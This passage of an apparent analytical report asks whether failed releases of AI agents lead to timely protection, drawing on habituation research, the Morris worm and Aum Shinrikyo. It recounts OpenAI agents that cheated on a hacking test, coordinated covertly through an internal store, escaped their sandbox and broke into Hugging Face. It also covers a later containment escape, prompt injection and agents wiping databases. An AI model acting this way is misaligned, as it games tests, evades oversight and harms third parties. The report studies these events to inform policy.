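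Van Dijcke and colleagues checked whether the response to alerts had faded for reasons other than people getting used to them. By the later months, phones no longer dropped in altitude after an alert, as they would have if people had switched to underground shelters. Nor could sheltering at home explain the decline, because people who were away from home showed the same one. False alarms didn't explain it either, because the response also faded where the alerts were more reliable. The response was weakest among people who had recently spent a long time under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8 to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later period would have been prevented if the response had not faded.

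So people can tire of warnings even when they are good and the danger is deadly. Fortunately, a failed release requires only attention from most people, whereas Ukrainians had to stop what they were doing several times a week for air-raid alerts.

### How NASA came to accept a known fault

Organisations can also get used to danger by gradually changing what they count as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the shuttle accident that killed all seven crew members. Wright's *Normalization of Deviance* (2025) recounts that NASA officials had repeatedly approved flights despite the known fault in the shuttle's rubber seals.

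Orange Pill Wiki's *Normalization of Deviance* divides Vaughan's account into four phases: observation, assessment, normalization and baseline shift. Engineers noticed that hot gas had eroded a seal, which wasn't supposed to happen. They examined the damage and judged the risk tolerable. After more flights returned safely, some erosion seemed routine, and only worse damage caused concern. Each approval looked reasonable next to the one before it, so nobody could point to a single decision where NASA had abandoned its standards.

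In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents. He observes that agents in everyday use already format hard drives, open random bug reports on GitHub and wipe companies' live databases. Users who see an agent work well most of the time begin to trust output they ought to check. Rehberger thinks this habit becomes more dangerous when an attacker exploits it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read.

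Willison (2025) had been worrying about the same thing. When he linked to Rehberger's essay that December, he asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm big enough to make headlines.

Rehberger's examples show that agents make serious mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that people's standards have slipped. Testing that would require following the same users or companies over time to see whether they gave their agents more freedom after each mishap that ended well. The popularity of OpenClaw, whose users commonly give it access to their email and passwords, could mean that standards have slipped, or that many newcomers never had strict ones.

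Vaughan's account also depends on an organisation making the same decision repeatedly. A company that hosts models does this, because after each incident it must decide how much freedom to allow its customers' agents. The account doesn't fit the people who release agents, who are mostly strangers to one another and share no safety rules that could erode. Normalization of deviance is therefore mainly a threat to the fourth link, because the companies best placed to stop a released agent may come to regard runaway agents as a routine nuisance.

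### Getting worse too gradually to notice

People can also fail to react because each event is only a little worse than the last. In the illustrative example with ten failures before the danger threshold, capability doubles every two attempts, so each agent is about 1.4 times as capable as the previous one. Someone who reacts only when an agent is at least twice as capable as its predecessor would ignore all ten failures, even though the tenth agent is about 23 times as capable as the first. Someone who compared each agent with the first would react to the third.

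Habituation weakens people's reaction to each failed release, but their alarm can still grow if the agents become capable quickly enough. Suppose each agent is 1.41 times as capable as the last, and people's alarm is proportional to capability, except that each failure weakens their reaction to the next by 20%. Their alarm would still grow by about 13% from one failure to the next, because 1.41 × 0.8 ≈ 1.13. It would shrink only if each failure weakened the reaction by more than about 29%. Nobody has measured this rate for AI incidents.

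A sudden jump in capability, by contrast, leaves fewer failures to learn from, but people are more likely to notice it. The outcry over the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern. If people had simply been growing used to escapes, the break-in should have drawn less attention than the escape Anthropic had disclosed three months earlier.

The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog is more pessimistic about gradual change. According to *Creeping in* (2025), he predicts that the AI industry will take everything it can and that "We will get used to it." He is writing about what companies do with AI rather than released agents, and he urges lawmakers to intervene before harmful practices become normal.

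### Public concern about AI since 2021

If people were becoming strongly habituated to AI incidents, public concern about AI should have fallen as incidents multiplied. Since December 2022, Pew Research Center (2026) has used the same wording to ask American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A 2021 version had slightly different wording. The latest survey had 3,488 participants and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

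| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (different wording) | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Public concern jumped by 14 points in the first half of 2023 and has barely moved since. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that the number of recorded incidents surged in the meantime. So the public as a whole has not become less worried, which counts against the simplest form of the objection. But three years of extra incidents haven't made people more worried either, which is a problem for anyone who expects concern to build as failures accumulate.

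A flat line could also hide a lot of habituation. If the number of incidents doubles every year and each one changes people's views half as much as the year before, their combined effect stays the same. The answers are also coarse, so a person who goes from mildly to extremely worried still counts as "more concerned". And views may be moving in different directions in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found growing concern among the young while the overall figure hardly changed.

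We also can't tell from the figures what people are worried about. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, so fear for jobs could be keeping concern high while people lose interest in rogue agents. Familiarity with AI may be lowering concern. The Next Web (2026) reports from Pew's data that 21% of American workers now use AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024. The jump in concern in 2023 is also hard to explain. It came soon after ChatGPT became popular and overlapped with ChaosGPT, but ChaosGPT had only 19 Twitter followers and is unlikely to have affected national opinion.

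The latest survey is also limited by its timing, because Pew finished it on 28 June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* describes another incident that became known that summer, in which Anthropic's Claude intruded on real computer networks after apparently mistaking them for part of a simulation. A later survey might show a reaction to these events. It would still provide little evidence of which policies people want, because the question is about feelings, and people who are equally worried may want very different laws.

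### When repeated failures teach people something

Investigators sometimes learn from a second or third failure what they couldn't learn from the first. In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed at Colorado Springs, and American investigators couldn't determine why. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, and in 1996 the pilots of a third briefly lost control but landed safely. By comparing the three flights, investigators concluded that the rudder could jam and move in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. They then revised their finding on the first crash.

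People could learn from failed releases in the same way, because luck makes any one of them a poor guide. Suppose that the typical survival time of released agents doubles with every second release, but that luck can easily double or halve the result (a standard deviation of one doubling). Each agent then has about a 36% chance of doing worse than the one before, so a person who follows the news would often hear that agents are getting weaker. Someone who fitted a line to the results of ten releases would expect to find growth of half a doubling per release, with a standard error of 0.11 doublings, and would be very unlikely to miss the trend.

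Flight recorders and a legal duty to investigate help air accident investigators make such comparisons. The nearest equivalent for agents is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for how far the agent exceeded its instructions and how much it tried to conceal, and 25 of the cases involve both. But the catalogue excludes agents that carry out a malicious owner's orders, so it doesn't cover releases like ChaosGPT.

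A fixed standard also protects against normalization of deviance. If a company decides in advance what it will do when an agent supports itself for three months, it can't easily persuade itself afterwards that three months is normal. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file such plans for a range of scenarios. Mengesha warns that the thresholds must be well chosen, since false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules.

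People are also more patient with false alarms when they understand the reasons for them. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, telling students the probability of frost improved their decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did. The equivalent for AI would be to say that a failed release makes a dangerous one somewhat more likely within two years, and by how much, instead of announcing that disaster is coming. This also gives critics less reason to suspect bad faith. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 35% of people defined a false alarm as a warning without a good basis, and some thought the forecasters were lying. An AI company that warns about the power of its own agents invites the same suspicion, because the warning also advertises them.

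Explanations matter most after a precaution has worked. Hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, left their homes in 2026 because of a forecast of huge waves. The damage was limited, and some people complained of an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, point out that good precautions can look like overreaction when the damage doesn't come. They recommend a public review after each event of what happened and why officials acted. A provider that shuts down a released agent within an hour will have the same problem, and could respond by publishing what the agent was about to do.

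The town of Carnation in Washington State had eight false alarms in four years from a siren meant to warn of a dam failure. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site after each alarm and nobody joined him. But the local centre for older people used the alarms to learn its evacuation procedures and is now better prepared. The centre had a plan that it could improve after each alarm, but other residents were only frightened again.

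Even people who are tired of warnings can recover their interest if the danger feels close. In Ukraine, the response to air-raid alerts was nearly twice as large on days when the government also issued a special nationwide warning about Russian operations. An unexpected loss may have a similar effect. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes an experiment in which people in the UK paid for protection against simulated extreme seasons. Those who had received many false alarms spent less when the next warning came, but those whose forecasts had often missed real extremes spent more, with or without a warning. Both effects were small compared with that of the stated probability. A release that unexpectedly hurts people might therefore undo some of the boredom caused by earlier failures.

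Habituation matters least when a single reaction has a lasting effect. Ukrainians had to respond to each new alert, but a website that starts requiring proof of identity after the third failed release can still require it at the tenth, even if no one is alarmed anymore.

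## Two earlier cases: the Morris worm and Aum Shinrikyo

No deliberately released AI agent has caused a catastrophe yet, so we can't tell from agents alone whether early failures lead to protection in time. We can follow two older cases much further. In 1988 an American graduate student released a self-copying computer program that went wrong within hours, and far larger outbreaks followed years later. Between 1990 and 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to commit mass murder, at first so ineptly that nobody noticed. Two cases remembered for their drama can't show how often early failures lead to good defences, but they do show which steps between failure and protection can go wrong.

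### A program that copied itself too often

A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the internet on 2 November 1988, using a computer at MIT to hide its origin. According to the Second Circuit's 1991 ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris*, he wanted to show how poor network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely while using too little computing time to be noticed. Eugene Spafford, who analysed the worm at Purdue University, is less sure of the motive in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, because Morris still hadn't explained it publicly fifteen years later. Spafford found that the worm contained no instructions to destroy anything, but also none to stop spreading.

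Morris knew that many copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm. The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy. But an administrator could have kept it out by making the computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

That rule is harmless if the checks are rare. Seven checks in a fortnight add about one extra copy to a computer, and that copy disappears when somebody restarts the machine, as people then did every week or two. But 70 checks in a single night add about ten copies, and Morris had badly underestimated how often the checks would happen. At the University of Utah, a standard measure of one machine's workload, normally below 10, rose to 100 within an hour of infection.

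Estimates of how many computers the worm infected differ by up to a factor of six, even though the failure was famous and highly visible. Newspapers reported 6,000, but nobody had counted them. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the figure came from an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines had caught the worm, which somebody then applied to the whole internet of about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users across the network put the total at between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

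University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm. A group at Berkeley sent out a partial repair before six the next morning, and most sites had removed the worm by the evening of 4 November. Better communication would have helped. During the first night, Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver it in time. Many sites disconnected themselves for safety, which also cut them off from the repairs. Luck limited the damage as well. Computer experts told GAO that, with a few changes, the worm could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks.

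### A new institution and an old flaw

DARPA, the US defence research agency, responded by setting up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Communications of the ACM dates CERT's founding to 14 November, twelve days after the worm's release, and GAO also gives mid-November. Spafford instead links it to a separate break-in on 29 November. The earlier date is more convincing, because two DARPA scientists had proposed such a team within days of the worm. DARPA (1988) did not announce the team until 13 December, which may explain the disagreement.

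CERT began with five people, more than a hundred specialists on call and no authority over anyone. Its main job was to pass on information and coordinate repairs, both of which had gone badly during the worm outbreak. Other organisations set up similar teams, and eventually there were more than 300 around the world.

The *New York Times* named Morris within three days of the worm's release, after a reporter confirmed his identity with at least two sources. No federal law specifically covered releasing a worm, and GAO thought it unclear whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 would fit every case. But a jury convicted Morris under the act in 1990, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

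Morris appealed, arguing that he had never intended to cause damage. Some of his defenders had gone further and argued that he deserved a reward, and that the victims deserved punishment for their poor security. The Second Circuit held that it didn't matter whether he intended damage, because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation. The ruling made "it was only an experiment" a much weaker legal defence. But Spafford doubts that the conviction deterred many people. By 2003, people had written tens of thousands of viruses and worms, and courts had convicted fewer than a dozen of those responsible.

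Software changed least after the worm. One way the worm broke into computers was through a buffer overflow, which happens when a program accepts more input than it has set aside memory for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to take control of the computer. Programmers knew about this kind of flaw before 1988, and after the worm everyone responsible for a network had reason to know about it.

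Nearly thirteen years later, the Code Red worm used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, describes two versions. The first appeared on 12 July 2001 and did little harm, because a programming mistake made every infected machine try the same list of addresses in the same order. Its failure gave defenders an extra week before someone released a version with the mistake corrected, which infected more than 359,000 computers in fourteen hours.

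In January 2003, the Slammer worm exploited another buffer overflow, which Microsoft had patched the previous year. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which eased the load on the network but came too late to prevent infections.

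Twenty years after Morris, the Conficker worm also spread through a buffer overflow, this time in Windows. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes a far more organised defence than in 1988. The worm's creators sent it orders through domain names that changed daily, so defenders registered those names first, about 500 a day. The creators then released a version that chose from more than 50,000 a day. The defenders disrupted the worm but never eradicated it. A column in Communications of the ACM reports that Conficker was still active at five million or more internet addresses in July 2009, although Microsoft had issued a patch nearly a month before the worm appeared.

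In 2025 the *Secure by Design Alert* from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still described buffer overflows as prevalent and called them "unforgivable defects". The ways to prevent them were already well known.

After the Morris worm, people set up an emergency service much faster than they fixed the flaws that had caused the emergency. A small team could start work within two weeks, but repairing the software required thousands of companies and administrators to spend money and put up with inconvenience. One large manufacturer told GAO that it had to prepare about twelve versions of each repair for its different machines, and that distributing a repair could cost millions of dollars. More than a month after the worm, several companies reportedly still hadn't supplied repairs for the flaws it had used. Some reforms did last. Spafford notes that later versions of Unix, the operating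 system the worm attacked, stopped leaving encrypted passwords where any user could read them.

### Aum's unnoticed attacks

Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. In February 1990 he and other members stood for parliament, and all of them lost badly. That spring the sect first attempted mass murder. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of the sect's weapons programmes by Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues, draws on interviews with imprisoned members. It describes how followers drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the spray may have contained no active toxin.

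In the summer of 1993 the sect sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, and local officials came to investigate, but the sect wouldn't let them in. The officials collected fluid from the outside of the building without knowing what it was. Members told investigators about the attack only after the arrests of 1995. Hiroshi Takahashi, Paul Keim and colleagues reported in the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in 2004 that the sample matched a weakened strain used in animal vaccines. They found no cases of anthrax among the neighbours.

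These failures met almost all the conditions of the early-warning argument. The attackers were malicious, they acted early and more than once, and their weapons didn't work. But they didn't announce what they were doing, and because the weapons hurt nobody, there were no victims to ask questions. Only the sect could learn from the failures, and it put more effort into chemical weapons, which it was better at making.

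### From Matsumoto to the Tokyo subway

On the night of 27 June 1994, members of the sect released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto. They were aiming at judges hearing a land dispute involving the sect. Seven people died soon afterwards and hundreds were injured. An eighth victim died in 2008.

This attack was public, and the authorities identified the gas within about a week, but they suspected the wrong person. Police focused on Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had called for help when his wife collapsed, because they found chemicals at his home. Newspapers treated him as the likely poisoner for months while his wife lay in a coma.

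Better evidence came from near the sect's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji, where residents complained of fumes in July. In November, police tests on soil from the area found traces left by sarin, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the finding on 1 January 1995. But officers were wary of moving against a registered religious organisation, several regional police forces held different parts of the case, and Japan had no law that specifically banned making sarin. Police eventually planned a large raid for 22 March.

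The sect expected the raid and attacked first. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and sending over 5,000 to hospitals. Police raided the sect's buildings two days later and arrested Asahara in May.

In April, within about a month of the attack, parliament banned making, possessing or releasing sarin. In December it gave the authorities more power to supervise religious organisations, and in 1999 it allowed them to monitor groups that had committed mass murder. But the delay in acting against the sect before the attack had more to do with working out who was responsible for the deaths in Matsumoto than with gaps in the law. Murder was already a crime, and police who had suspected the sect in July 1994 could have investigated it for those deaths.

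The incomplete warning still saved lives, probably many. After the newspaper report in January, the sect destroyed most of its sarin and took apart its production plant to hide the evidence. It then had to make the gas for the subway attack in a hurry, and the result was impure. The sect also timed the attack partly to disrupt the raid. A crackdown on people preparing to release AI agents could likewise push some of them into acting early, though with weaker agents than they had hoped to use.

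### Where the chain broke

The table compares the early events on the links of the argument. The later dangers are the large worms from 2001 onwards for the Morris worm and the subway attack for Aum Shinrikyo.

| Early event | Visible? | Attributed? | Answered? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes, within hours | Yes, within three days | Yes, with a response team and a conviction, but the type of flaw remained common | For emergency coordination, yes; for the flaw, no |
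| Aum's biological attacks, 1990–93 | Only as a bad smell, in one case | Not until after the arrests of 1995 | No | No |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Yes, at once | To the wrong man at first; evidence against the sect came after five months | Police planned a raid | No, by two days |

The Morris worm resembles a released AI agent more closely than Aum's weapons do. It was self-copying software that one person could launch without a factory or a conspiracy. Its author was also easy to forgive, as a performance artist whose agent got out of control might be. But the worm could only do what Morris had programmed it to do, so blocking the methods it used to break in would stop every copy. An AI agent can look for new methods when its first ones are blocked, at least if its model is good enough.

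The legal precedent may also be narrower than it seems. Morris wrote his worm to break into computers, and the court relied on that intention. A person who tells an agent to earn money, and then finds that it has broken into a company's network to do so, could argue that they never intended a break-in.

Aum's case is most relevant to visibility and attribution. People who release agents maliciously would keep their failures quiet, as the sect did, and victims of a more successful agent may blame the wrong person first. In other ways the sect was easier to catch, because it needed land, buildings, chemicals and many helpers, and its neighbours could smell what it was doing. Someone running a downloaded model needs much less and leaves fewer traces. The police could also end the sect's programme by arresting its leaders, but arresting one person who releases agents would not stop others with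 the same model.

The largest difference is that someone who releases an AI agent can later get a more capable one without learning anything. If the agent fails in spring, they can put a newer model into the same harness in autumn. Aum's biologists failed in 1990 and were still failing in 1993, because nobody else was going to supply them with a better weapon. Morris's successors had to find new flaws and write new worms. If capability doubles every six months, as in the earlier illustrative example, an agent would become about 2.8 times as capable in nine months, the time between the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks. In that example, agents pass the danger threshold after two and a half years, about a fifth of the time between the Morris worm and Code Red.

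Defenders also benefit from models being public. Nobody outside Aum could measure how close its scientists were to a working weapon, but anyone can test a public model on the day it comes out. Defenders therefore don't have to wait for one person's attempt to fail to learn what the next person who launches an agent will be able to do.

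## Whether governments and companies act on AI failures

The fourth link in the argument is that institutions act once people take a failure seriously. Institutions did very little after the known deliberate releases. They did much more after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being ordered to, but most of that response addressed a different problem.

### How a shock changes policy

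Governments often ignore a problem for years and then act on it within weeks. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained this with three largely independent streams: the problems that worry people, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as a change of government. Policy changes when somebody joins the three, and Kingdon called the short period when this is possible a policy window. A disaster can open a window by making a problem urgent, but it doesn't supply a solution, so officials in a hurry tend to pick from existing proposals.

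In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Thomas Birkland describes a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or could do more, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. He found that its effect depends on whether an organised group is ready to use it. For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the *Exxon Valdez* spill happened in 1989, and it passed a law the next year.

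By this definition, the known releases of AI agents barely qualify as focusing events. They were sudden enough, but they did little harm, and most officials probably never heard of them.

### After ChaosGPT, OpenClaw and Automaton

ChaosGPT harmed no one, so there was no victim to complain. Neither OpenAI, which hosted the model it used, nor any government is known to have acted against its anonymous maker.

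Website owners did more about the loosely supervised agents of 2026. Moltbook's makers fixed their exposed database after Wiz reported it, Wikipedia's volunteers blocked agents that edited without permission, and GitHub banned the account of OpenLife's agent sami. They could act quickly because leaks, vandalism and spam were familiar problems. But they only removed one agent or fixed one security flaw at a time, and anybody could start another agent the same day.

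Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a clearer choice with Conway's Automaton. Its cloud service offered their models to agents designed to run without a human, and any of the three could have refused to supply those agents. None is known to have done so. They may not have been able to tell an automaton from any other customer of the service, and the automatons had done no obvious harm.

None of these releases is known to have led to a new law or a prosecution. This is a problem for the early-warning argument, which depends on minor failures prompting institutions to act. Restraint may still have been sensible, since a government that legislated after every minor prank would pass many bad laws.

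### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The July attack began with agents trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal store. In May, during earlier training, agents had started leaving notes for each other in that store, and one had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the store in July didn't understand how serious it was. They rebuilt the store and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

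OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. The agents looked for answers on other companies' systems. They found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, exploited two previously unknown flaws and gained administrator access to several groups of servers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives California's figures of about 700 agents and two and a half days.

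The effort was also pointless. Most of the agents already had the answer to their task but believed the grading program would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't been running it on these tests. It later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several other signs the company missed.

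### Three explanations of the attack

People who had long feared AI saw the attack as confirmation. In an Associated Press story, Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it a warning "to not make them smarter". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called it a "wake-up call".

Others thought the incident was a normal early problem with a new technology. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that people have carried out cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that models which can attack can also help defenders. He also noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors take reports of dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Some sceptics added that a company which had switched off safeguards for a test shouldn't have been very surprised by the result.

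The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports a third explanation, from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. He calls the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and dismisses talk of "rogue AI systems run amok".

People who agree that an event was serious may still push for different responses because they explain it differently. Soares wants an international agreement to stop making models more capable, Thickstun's view suggests better security, and Bonta wants a court to discipline one company.

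### What the attack caused, and what merely followed

Much of what happened in the following months would have happened anyway or also had another cause. The table sorts the main events by how closely they were connected to the attack.

| Event in 2026 | Connection to the attack |
|---|---|
| June: President Trump orders a system for vetting advanced models before release | None, because it came first |
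| July–August: OpenAI isolates its tests better and monitors them more closely | Direct |
| August: OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Partial, because another model had triggered a separate rule |
| August: OpenAI dissolves its Preparedness team | Unclear, and it may have weakened oversight |
| August–November: States investigate OpenAI, and California sues | Direct, though California's case includes other incidents |
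| September–October: OpenAI pauses again and moves its most advanced training offline | Indirect, because a second escape was the immediate cause |
| October–December: The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic and prepares formal investigations | Direct, together with Anthropic's own incidents |

The August pause, when OpenAI stopped training models meant for release and put its largest planned run on hold, is the hardest of these to explain because the attack was not the only possible reason for it. OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the policy already committed the company to pausing at that level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct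 reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and Astra as reasons for urgency. There was also political pressure from Senator Bernie Sanders, who, according to the technology site TechSpot, had threatened Senate action just over a week earlier against companies that refused to slow down.

If the policy would have required a pause anyway, the attack was only part of the reason for it. The company did roughly what it had promised, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants companies to decide in advance what they will do when a model becomes dangerous.

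OpenAI estimates that the other safeguards add about 20% on average to the computing needed for parts of its training. Staff who receive a severe alert must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

The measures OpenAI adopted after the July attack weren't enough. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains them without access to the live internet and intends to continue doing so until its safeguards improve, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. This rule is stricter than any it adopted after the July attack, and OpenAI introduced it only after a second failure.

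The attack may also have encouraged other companies to be more open. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found and disclosed break-ins by its own models after OpenAI's announcement. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes Meta's disclosure in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system. The order of events doesn't prove that one disclosure led to the next, but a company has reason to search its own records after a competitor's embarrassment.

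OpenAI split up the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news article. That could weaken oversight or only rearrange it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

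### Prosecutors used the laws they already had

American states reacted first, when fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence. Park writes in the news site Forkast that the White House was seeking voluntary cooperation on the same day. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

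At least one of these offices misdescribed what had happened. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the model was for internal use only and had escaped from a test. Officials who confuse an escape with a release could easily write a rule that addresses the wrong problem.

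California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's general law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. It didn't rely on SB 53, whose reporting threshold the attack had not met. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices.

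The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has reported as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. Forlini cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher total, but the order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

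OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that this number comes from OpenAI's own reports, and that the incidents were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that looks carefully for its own failures and reports them gives prosecutors more to use against it. If the lawsuit makes other companies less willing to look, it could weaken the second link in the argument while strengthening the fourth. No court has ruled on the case yet.

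The European Union also had a law in place, the AI Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission asked both companies for information in October and plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The act exempts some research, and the companies' models were still in testing when they escaped. However, KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers of developing them. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has not fined either company over the incidents.

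Members of Congress called for mandatory safety tests and promoted an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But the most forceful official responses by early December came from people who already had a law to enforce, which is unsurprising because making a new law takes longer than using an old one. Kingdon's account would predict this. It also suggests that officials would respond slowly to a deliberate release that no existing law clearly covers.

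### Whom people blame

The attack drew a far stronger response than any deliberate release, and that response was aimed at the developer. According to KQED, OpenAI told its models to hack but didn't tell them to leave the test or break into another company. ChaosGPT's maker had given it a malicious order, but no outsider had given one here, so Bonta could blame the company that built and tested the models.

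But the two kinds of failure differ in other ways too. The July attack on Hugging Face had a well-known victim and a rich company to sue, and the agents did real damage. None of this was true of ChaosGPT. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to hijack a German website in May either, yet officials did nothing at the time because they didn't know whose agents were responsible. So publicity and severity seem to matter at least as much as the absence of an order. Nobody has yet deliberately released an agent that did as much damage as the Hugging Face attack, and prosecutors might pursue such a case just as hard.

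The measures that followed the attack would do little to stop a deliberate release. Offline training and better sandboxes keep agents inside a company's computers, but they don't affect somebody who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. In OpenAI's later tests, a model was sometimes over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's harness and standard instructions. But a person releasing an agent chooses the harness and instructions, so they can leave those protections out.

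OpenAI expects open-weight models to match the attackers' abilities soon and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks. To reduce that danger, companies would have to change which weights they publish, or hosting companies would have to check who runs agents on their servers.

### Deliberate releases against eight criteria

In 2026 a group of researchers who want to halt the development of more capable general AI proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. They applied the criteria to AI-caused pandemics, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure, and left for future work the rogue agents that people create on purpose. The grades below are this report's own, on the researchers' scale of pass, uncertain and fail. Harmless failures like ChaosGPT are graded separately from a release that seriously hurts people but falls short of catastrophe.

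| Criterion | What it requires | Harmless failure | Harmful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Pass | Uncertain |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to respond | Pass | Uncertain |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Fail | Pass |
| Sudden | Its effects arrive within a short time | Uncertain | Uncertain |
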